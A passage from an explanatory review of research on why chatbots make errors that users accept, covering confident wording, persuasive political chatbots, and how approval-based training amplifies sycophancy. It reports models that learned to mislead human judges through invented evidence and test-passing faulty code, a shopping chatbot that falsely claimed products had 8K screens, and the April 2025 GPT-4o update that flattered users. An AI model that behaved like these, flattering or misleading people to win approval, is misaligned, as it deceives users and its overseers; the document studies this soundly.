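Park and colleagues found a weaker effect. They varied the wording of the explanations, from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "without doubt". Participants reported an error in 50 percent of the hedged explanations and 41 percent of the confident ones, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. The percentages seem to include sound explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The two results are compatible, because "I am not sure that the answer is A" is a much more direct warning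 than an isolated "perhaps", and people have their own moral opinions to rely on.

A warning about uncertainty can also lower confidence without making people more discerning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that one way of showing a model's uncertainty lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, but found no sign that the drop was larger when the model was wrong.

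In tests that Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) report in *Wrong with Confidence*, models were wrong less often when they sounded sure. The researchers put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can run. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. Answers without a hedge such as "I think" or "might" were wrong 40 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent of hedged answers. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, as did 89 percent of the right ones.

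Confident wording therefore went with fewer errors. Only 17 percent of the answers contained a hedge, though the researchers had told the models to answer concisely, which may have removed some hedges. If users accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers that sound sure and 40 percent of the wrong ones that sound doubtful (both rates are invented), 27.7 percent of all answers would be both wrong and accepted. Multiplying the average error and acceptance rates predicts 28.7 percent. Hedges make that estimate slightly too high, but they are too rare and too loosely tied to errors to protect users much.

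Asking a model how confident it is doesn't fully solve the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave higher confidence estimates for an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, and that this made the estimates less accurate.

### Why scoring might produce confident errors

Adding "I'm sure" to a correct answer doesn't make it wrong. But a model that answers when it should admit ignorance will make more errors, and it may sound as if it knows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the way developers score models encourages this. ("Hallucinations" are plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact.)

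Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so guessing is always the best policy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in their 2025 preprint and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one could give partial credit.

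Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods. On a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer 4,326 of these questions twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts were inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave this safeguard out.

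Penalising errors would change the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right would score an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is more than zero only if p exceeds t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it would do better to respond "I don't know".

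This explains how scoring could raise errors. The argument that scoring also makes people more likely to accept the wrong answers, which it would have to do to be a common cause, is weaker. A model that says "I think it's 1821" will usually get the point if the date is right, so scoring puts more pressure on models to answer than to sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a bias among human raters towards confident answers, which could add the pressure to sound sure.

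Sadi and colleagues' results fit the theory but don't test it, because they did not vary how the models were scored in training. When a question lacked a key detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise answered. Those answers were wrong 52 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for complete questions, yet the models hedged their wrong answers about equally often in both cases (27 and 22 percent).

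If models sounded doubtful whenever they were likely to be wrong, users would be most careful then, and they would trust fewer wrong answers than the error rate multiplied by the trust rate predicts. Guesses that sound like knowledge remove this protection and raise the rate of trusted errors back towards that product. The rate would exceed the product only if wrong answers sounded *more* convincing than right ones.

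### Political chatbots that were more persuasive and less accurate

The best evidence that one feature can both persuade people and produce errors comes from politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Another model with web search then checked 466,769 factual claims from the chats, and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

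In each conversation, the researchers told the model to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Telling it to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. It also lowered the share of claims that were accurate, from 78 percent under the other strategies to 62 percent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

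Other changes had mixed effects:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models: a second model picks the reply most likely to persuade | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models: further training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Largest Llama model: told to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

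Hackenburg and colleagues think the models persuaded people mainly through the number of factual claims they made, which explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. We would expect these results if persuasion and errors had a common cause, namely the number of claims packed into a conversation.

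In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent were inaccurate, which is nearly seven inaccurate claims. Across the experiments, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16 percent were inaccurate, which is about one.

But making a model more persuasive doesn't have to make it less accurate. Further training on persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Among models given the same training for conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

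These experiments also measured opinions about policies rather than belief in particular claims. A participant could have been persuaded by the true claims and dismissed the false ones. The chatbots' task was to persuade, which could have led them to keep making factual claims after the well-supported ones ran out. That pressure may be absent when a chatbot answers a question about tax or medicine.

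### Which of the three could be a common cause?

| Feature | Does it raise acceptance? | Does it raise errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Probably. Good evidence that it raises confidence in an answer, but little on behaviour | Unclear. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, and packing in claims made political chatbots less accurate, but longer replies in the warmth experiments were slightly more accurate |
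| Confident wording | Probably. Strong evidence that it raises confidence in an answer, mixed evidence on agreement and trust | Probably not by itself. Rewarding guesses could produce confident errors, but this is a theory with only indirect support |
| Explanation | Yes for right answers, on moderate evidence. Weaker evidence for wrong ones | No sign that it does. Reasoning before answering may reduce errors |

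Confident wording and explanations seem to raise trust but not errors. Length is the strongest candidate for a cause of both, but mainly when the extra words add factual claims and the answer is meant to persuade.

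## How training on human approval could produce both failures

Developers train a chatbot partly on people's opinions of its answers. If people tend to approve of certain wrong answers, this training could teach the chatbot to give them more often, and the same tendency could lead users to accept them. Sycophancy, warmth and fluency might then all stem from this tendency.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People called raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores new answers by predicting how much raters would like them. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to its original behaviour.

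Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that if rhetoric sways raters, the reward model will probably learn to score it highly, and a chatbot that uses rhetoric to earn high scores will sway other people too. More generally, the hypothesis is that whatever makes raters approve a wrong answer will later make users accept it, so the same training selects for both model errors and user overtrust.

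Selecting answers by human approval is more likely to make errors more convincing than to make them more common. Suppose an untrained chatbot answers a question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. Raters approve 48 of the right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. If training left only the kinds of answers that raters approve, 10 in every 58 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 40 to 17 percent. But users who judged as the raters did would accept all the wrong answers instead of a quarter of them, so the share of answers that are both wrong and accepted would rise from 10 to 17 percent. Training would increase errors as well only if raters preferred some wrong answers to right ones.

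### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases one kind of error, agreement with a user's false belief. (They are a different team from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, who studied how models treat users' claims as evidence.)

They describe training as a reweighting of the answers the model would have given beforehand, its base answers. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(βr), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. For any request that contains a false belief, they prove that

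change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where A is 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the average weight of all the base answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have higher weights on average than the rest, and only then does training increase agreement. Because A has just two values, the formula simplifies to

change in agreement = a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

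where a is the share of base answers that agree, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the others.

One of their test questions asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and the user wrongly suggests that it can. Suppose 20 percent of base answers agree with the user, with an average weight of 1.5, and the rest have an average weight of 1.0. Then Z is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.1, and the share of answers that agree rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.07, from 20 to about 27 percent.

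This kind of training amplifies a tendency the model already has. The factor a(1 − a) is small when the model gives nearly the same verdict every time. With the same weights, a model that agreed in 1 percent of its answers before training would agree in only 1.5 percent afterward.

### How a small bias among raters grows

The rewards come from raters' choices. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60 percent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the agreeing answer's reward is about 0.41 higher. When β is 1, this difference gives the weights in the muscle example, so a mild preference among raters is enough to cause the rise to 27 percent.

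Harder training has a larger effect. The table applies the formula to the same model, assuming that all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections have another:

| Training pressure (β) | Agreement if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time | Agreement if raters choose the correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
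| 5 | 65% | 3% |

Shapira and colleagues measure bias among raters as the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, taken over every pairing of the two. If this average is positive and the reward model can reproduce raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers earn higher rewards on average, and gentle training increases agreement. If the reward model only approximates the preferences, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the approximation error.

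Averaging log-odds gives a different result from counting votes. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers are subtle, and raters prefer them to a correction 60 percent of the time. The other tenth are grovelling, and raters prefer them 1 percent of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54 percent of all pairs, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so very light training slightly reduces agreement. At a β of 1, however, agreement rises from 20 to 25 percent, because training has removed nearly all the grovelling answers and made the subtle ones more common. The sycophancy that remains is the kind people don't object to, like the agreement that most students in the debugging study failed to notice.

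### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions to which a user had added an opinion or an objection. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 giving the facts, then scored them all with public reward models. The supportive answers had a higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

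They then had another model answer the same prompts several times and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, but less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority. Optimising for approval can therefore teach a model to flatter people or to correct them, depending on which the raters reward.

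This test is fairly easy for the theory to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. Still, the result shows that a gap measured on staged answers predicts what happens to a different model's ordinary answers. The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain, because the supportive answers may have scored well partly for their encouraging style, and because some of the listed prompt types have the user suggesting the correct answer, where rewarding agreement would be right.

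The three reward models in that experiment gave similar results, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found large differences among five others. It measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switched when a user suggested a wrong one. The rates ranged from 12 to 87 percent, depending on the reward model and the set of questions.

Evidence about the raters themselves points to a weaker bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that in an Anthropic dataset, one of the best predictors of which answer people chose was whether it matched the user's beliefs and preferences, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined that dataset and two others, and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They labelled the answers with an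 AI grader that matched human verdicts about 92 percent of the time.

The percentages below follow from their published figures. They cover only pairs in which one answer had the fault and the other did not, so 50 percent would mean that raters were indifferent to it:

| Dataset | Raters chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Raters chose the answer that wrongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 58% | 41% |
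| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters had at most a modest preference for unwarranted agreement, and a stronger dislike of unwarranted disagreement. That dislike is reasonable. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, if users in a dataset are mostly right, agreement may be rewarded for good reasons and the model may still learn to treat agreement in general as good. If so, a reward model could score sycophancy highly even though the raters did not favour it.

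They tested amplification by training a small Llama model on rewards from an AI judge, rather than on these choices. One set of grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, and another emphasised their opposites. The first set produced 0.3 percentage points more unwarranted agreement than the second after 10 training steps, and 3 points more after 1,000. The gap grew with training, as the theory predicts, but it was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

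Sycophancy can also arise without biased raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the choice of "teacher" model that generates the training examples, even when those examples are neutral. This process does not select errors for how convincing they are, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect users to accept them especially often.

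### Do people approve more wrong answers after training?

Wen and colleagues tested the other half of the hypothesis in 2024, using small models that are now far out of date. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five freelance readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for judging correctly.

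The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code. People approved wrong answers much more often after training:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
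|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the students' own tests. Models rewarded for true correctness instead of human approval became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

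Accuracy barely changed after training on the imperfect rewards. The experiment is therefore evidence that such training makes people accept more errors, but not that it makes the model produce more.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute even the first conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the reading questions were unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The reward model received no passages, so it could not score answers for correctness. Persuasiveness was therefore the main thing training could improve. After training, the chatbot chose the same option, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

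The critics repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model and full passages, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. This time, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. The critics didn't repeat the human study, so they can't say whether people would still have approved more of the remaining errors. The example of the 58 approved answers shows that this can happen even when accuracy rises.

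*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents, and that developers with less computing power commonly cut texts short. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a model of poor supervision, but a weak defence of the claim that the experiment shows what standard training does. The results probably apply best to questions that raters can't check, where a persuasive wrong answer is rewarded as much as a right one.

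Later work found a similar pattern in simulated shopping. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. A language model played the shopper and rated each conversation as soon as it ended. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the purchases got worse, until on average they were worse than buying nothing. One trained chatbot told a shopper who wanted an 8K screen that two products had one, when neither did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that training raised satisfaction in a marketplace test but increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language.

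Liang and colleagues then tested their chatbots on real people. Participants made worse choices with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings than with the one trained on ratings given after the simulated shopper had learned how the purchase turned out. Because the participants had taken no part in the training, this is some of the best evidence that errors which please raters can also affect what users do. But they depended on the chatbot for the facts, whereas most people asking about their health or taxes can look for a second source.

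### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial chatbot failed in much the way the theory describes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not isolate the effect of the new signal, and it suspected that changes to the chatbot's memory of users had also contributed.

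Before the release, some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off". But a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, other tests looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, but their approval was poor evidence that the training had worked, because the training had taught the model to win approval.

The episode shows that a chatbot can become more sycophantic while early users rate it well. The published account doesn't cover how often people believed or acted on the bad answers, so we can't tell from it whether they also accepted errors more often.

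### From raters to users

The theorem explains why a model might agree with false beliefs, but it doesn't cover what users do with the answer. We can infer users' acceptance from raters' approval only if we assume that the same weakness affects both groups, and whether it does depends on why the raters approved.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. A rater may know that the user is wrong and still prefer the kinder reply. Training on such choices should produce answers that users like, but people can like an answer without believing it. Alternatively, the rater may share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. Users with the same misconception will then probably accept that answer for the same reason, which makes the case for a common cause much stronger.

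If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be greatest when people rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is, but did not test this. The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined give mixed support. Chatbot Arena's raters vote on answers to their own requests. When they made a false claim about morals or relationships, they preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values, the figure was −2 points. But HH-RLHF, whose raters only imagined having written the requests, had the strongest overall preference for agreement. The datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions, any of which could explain the results.

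Users may not share some of the raters' weaknesses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions in which raters work can bias many of them in the same direction, so checking whether they agree won't reveal the problem. A user who reads the answer at home, with more at stake, may not have that bias. But raters usually have the advantage of seeing two answers side by side. If one says that muscle turns into fat and the other says it doesn't, the rater at least knows that one of them is wrong, while a user who sees only the first has no such warning.

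If users do share the raters' weaknesses, training should produce more errors on questions where people find the false answer more appealing, and fewer where they prefer the correction. Within a single chatbot, mistakes would then be concentrated on the questions where users are least likely to catch them.

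## Separating a common cause from hard questions and earned trust

Chatbots can also make more mistakes on the questions where users are least likely to catch them simply because those questions are hard. A chatbot may answer a question about a rare drug interaction incorrectly, and the user may be unable to spot the error however the answer is worded. Difficulty is then a common cause, but making the chatbot less warm or sycophantic would not remove it. People may also trust a chatbot because it has usually been right, rather than because of its style.

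### Why separate systems fail on the same inputs

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs would tend to fail together even if the teams had no contact.

Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that fail on input x. This measures how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs at random. On input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)². The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so if p is the average failure rate of a single program,

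probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ(x)

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, and multiplying those rates gives a 25 percent chance that both land tails. The actual chance is 26 percent, the average of 16 percent under the first condition and 36 percent under the second. It is higher because the same condition changes the odds for both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

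The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is unlikely for any real task. The problem remains even when failure rates are low. In one example, each program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs makes failure about 100 times less likely, but multiplying the probabilities as if failures were independent gives an improvement of more than 100,000 times.

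Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to teams that use different methods and so find different inputs difficult. The variance then becomes a covariance:

probability that both fail = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A(x) and θ_B(x)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that tend to cause failures with method A are easy for method B, the two programs will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from one experiment and a negative one in another, though the negative case was rather contrived.

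A chatbot and its user differ far more than two teams of programmers, so this second formula suits them better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI systems in which one model writes software and another looks for flaws. The covariance is between the probability that the first model makes an error on a task and the probability that the second misses it. If both probabilities rise with difficulty, the covariance can't be negative. For a chatbot, the second probability is the chance that a user would accept a wrong answer to the question. Both are probably higher for obscure medical questions. But some models miscount the letters in a word, which anyone can check, and questions like that lower the covariance.

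The formula assumes that nothing else links the two failures once we know the question. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, caution that most such models make restrictive assumptions and work well for versions developed "in rigorous isolation". Users don't meet that condition if they read the chatbot's answer before judging it.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

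For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. In 1984 they ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

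Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. Based on the published statistics, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so they were not the result of local habits. One was a geometry error in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle they form, which must be either 180 degrees or zero, but more than one student forgot one of these cases.

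When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the replies were similar, as we would expect if some parts were hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson also suggest another explanation for shared faults: testing may catch the unusual faults and miss the common misconceptions. Something similar could happen with chatbots. If developers mainly fix the errors that users notice, the errors that remain will be the ones users accept.

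The experiment covered one task and fairly short programs, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Backups can still help, since Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs.

### Cancers that are hard for both radiologists and AI

Programmers think in similar ways, so their shared mistakes may tell us little about people and machines. Breast screening offers a closer comparison. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read each scan independently. Experts looked back at earlier scans that both radiologists had called normal and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and missed. The researchers then tested two AI models, called GMIC and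 GLAM:

| Cancers | Found by GMIC | Found by GLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Missed earlier by both radiologists | 83.0% | 79.8% |
| All others | 89.5% | 87.3% |

Both models had a miss rate about 1.6 times as high for cancers that radiologists had missed as for other cancers. They also did worse when two experts disagreed about where a cancer was. GMIC found 95.5 percent of cancers when the experts' markings agreed almost perfectly and 90.8 percent when they agreed poorly. Small tumour size doesn't fully explain the pattern, because both models did better on the group of smallest tumours than on the cancers radiologists had missed.

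This is good evidence that people and AI find some, but not all, of the same images hard. It is weaker evidence that AI would have caught the missed cancers in time, because the models were presumably given the later scans. They also found nearly nine in ten of the cancers that experts couldn't see on the earlier scans even in hindsight. The radiologists worked without AI, so the study doesn't show whether they would have accepted a mistaken all-clear from it.

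### How difficulty can look like an effect of style

Suppose half of the questions that people ask a chatbot are easy and half are hard. It gets 4 percent of the easy ones wrong, and users accept 40 percent of those errors. It gets 16 percent of the hard ones wrong, and users accept 80 percent of those. Tone makes no difference to any of these invented rates. But the chatbot is warm in 80 percent of its answers to hard questions and 20 percent of its answers to easy ones, perhaps because people ask hard questions when they are worried. A researcher who ignored difficulty would find:

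| Tone | Wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.4% | 60% | 3.8% |
| Warm | 13.6% | 78% | 10.6% |

Warmth appears to double the errors and make users less critical, yet changing the tone would achieve nothing.

The cause can't be inferred from the size of the covariance. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood explains joint failures by differences in failure probability between operating environments. The arithmetic is the same whether those environments differ in the difficulty of the question, the tone of the answer or the mood of the user.

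Researchers who want to adjust for difficulty first have to measure it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) proves that a flexible enough account of hidden differences between questions can explain any pattern of joint failures without assuming a direct link between the systems. A researcher can therefore always define difficulty in a way that fits the data.

A poor measure of difficulty can also hide a common cause. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, a type of prediction model, to guess whether people earned more than $50,000. When they estimated each case's difficulty from the forests' mistakes, the forests' errors looked unrelated. The correlation reappeared when they added other kinds of model to the estimate. Similarly, if researchers rated questions' difficulty by how often warm chatbots got them wrong, errors due to warmth would look like errors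 due to difficulty.

How hard a question seems may have a different effect from how hard it is. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if they rated the question as difficult for the chatbot, with the odds of acceptance about 85 percent lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in the rating. They gave the rating after answering, so some may have rejected the answer first and then decided the question must be hard. But if people really are warier of questions that look hard, the most dangerous questions will be hard ones that look easy. Consistent with this, people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept wrong answers about it.

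### When trust follows accuracy

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people relied less on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes.

Mistakes on easy tasks seem to damage users' trust more than mistakes on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that people judged a model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy than on tasks described as difficult or impossible, and Raux and Dreyfuss, who found something similar. A chatbot that fails only on hard questions may therefore keep more of its users' trust than one that makes the same number of mistakes on easy ones.

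The experiment on consistently wrong assistants suggests that people lose trust only over errors they notice. Yazan and colleagues found no sign that receiving a wrong answer to the first question made people less likely to accept wrong answers overall, though their estimate is imprecise. This matters most for sycophancy. A user who already holds a false belief is unlikely to notice the error when a chatbot endorses it, so sycophantic errors may do little to reduce trust.

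Trust in turn affects how much people check. Of the participants whose browsing Yazan and colleagues tracked, 82 consulted non-AI sources for all six questions and 63 for none. A one standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about 93 percent lower odds of opening such a source. Participants were not detectably more likely to check when the chatbot's answer was wrong.

If a good record makes people trust a chatbot and check it less, they will miss a larger share of its errors as those errors become rarer. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and users respond by accepting 90 percent of the wrong answers instead of 50 percent. The share of all answers that are wrong and accepted still falls, from 5 percent to 0.9 percent, but it would have fallen to 0.5 percent if users had kept accepting only half of the wrong answers.

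The evidence is stronger for the link between trust and checking than for the link between reliability and complacency. Yazan and colleagues gave everyone the same number of wrong answers, so their experiment can't show whether rarer errors would have made people less careful. Trust also changes within a session. In *Adjust for Trust*, an assistant that adapted to the user's current level of trust reduced over-reliance when trust was high and under-reliance when it was low.

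Earned trust is more likely to hide a common cause than to be mistaken for one. In the earlier example, a company's new model is both warmer and more accurate than its old one. Someone comparing the two could conclude that warmth is harmless, even though the new model might have done better still with a plainer tone.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could rule out hard questions and earned trust as explanations by randomly assigning people to a plain or an ingratiating version of the same model. They would let each version make its own mistakes on the same questions, so difficulty could not explain a difference between the groups. Past experience could not explain it either, because chance would spread trusting and sceptical people across both groups. If the researchers made the ingratiating version by retraining, they should also retrain the plain version on the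 same conversations in their original tone, since retraining can itself cause errors.

Randomising which answers are correct, as Yazan and colleagues did, is not enough to test whether warmth causes both errors and overtrust. They made half of the answers wrong for everyone, whether the chatbot was warm or neutral, so warmth could not affect the error rate. The covariance between errors and acceptance due to warmth depends on its effect on errors multiplied by its effect on acceptance, so it was zero by design.

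Letting errors arise naturally creates a different problem, because the two versions will make different mistakes. If the ingratiating version errs mainly when users hold a false belief, people will accept more of its errors even if its tone doesn't affect them. A difference in how often people accept wrong answers could then reflect which errors the model made rather than how it worded them. The joint failure rate avoids this problem because it is calculated over everyone assigned to each version, including those who got correct answers.

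To isolate the effect on acceptance, the researchers could run a second experiment using wrong answers the models had given. Each participant would see one of them, worded either plainly or ingratiatingly. Both versions would have the same content, so only the wording could make a difference.

Ghanem's proposed ratio would also help. It divides the rate at which a checker misses a model's own errors by the rate at which the checker misses independently planted errors. If users accept 65 percent of a chatbot's own errors but only 50 percent of planted ones, the ratio is 1.3, and the chatbot tends to make errors that its users are less likely to catch. The planted errors have to be about as noticeable as real ones, or the ratio will mostly measure how well the researchers wrote them.

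The researchers' analysis should allow for differences between people and between questions. Statisticians do this with *random effects*, which give each person and each question a separate baseline. In the model that Yazan and colleagues fitted to wrong answers, someone one standard deviation more inclined than average to agree with the chatbot had about four times the average person's odds of agreeing. A question one standard deviation more misleading than average roughly doubled the odds.

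The researchers should also compare the versions separately on easy and hard questions. They could score difficulty by giving the questions to a varied set of other models and to people working without AI. Random assignment already prevents difficulty from biasing the overall comparison, but splitting the questions would show whether the trait does most of its harm on hard ones. They could also check, within each version, whether users accept errors most readily on the questions that most often produce them. That would measure how much the questions themselves contribute to joint failures, separately from style.

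### How many people the experiment needs

The sample sizes below give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, with one question per person. They are based on the earlier example, in which half the conversations had plain answers, half had ingratiating answers, and phi was 0.034.

An analyst looking for that correlation in the chatbot's logs would need about

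(1.96 + 0.84)² / φ² = 7.85 / 0.00116 ≈ 6,800 conversations

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Even this assumes the analyst can see whether each user would have accepted a wrong answer, which nobody can observe when the answer is right.

Proving that errors are not linked can take even more data. Amoei and colleagues suggest that hospitals should require shared errors to be less than 1.2 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. In their example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass this test in only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

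Comparing the two versions directly takes far fewer people. The number needed for each version is about

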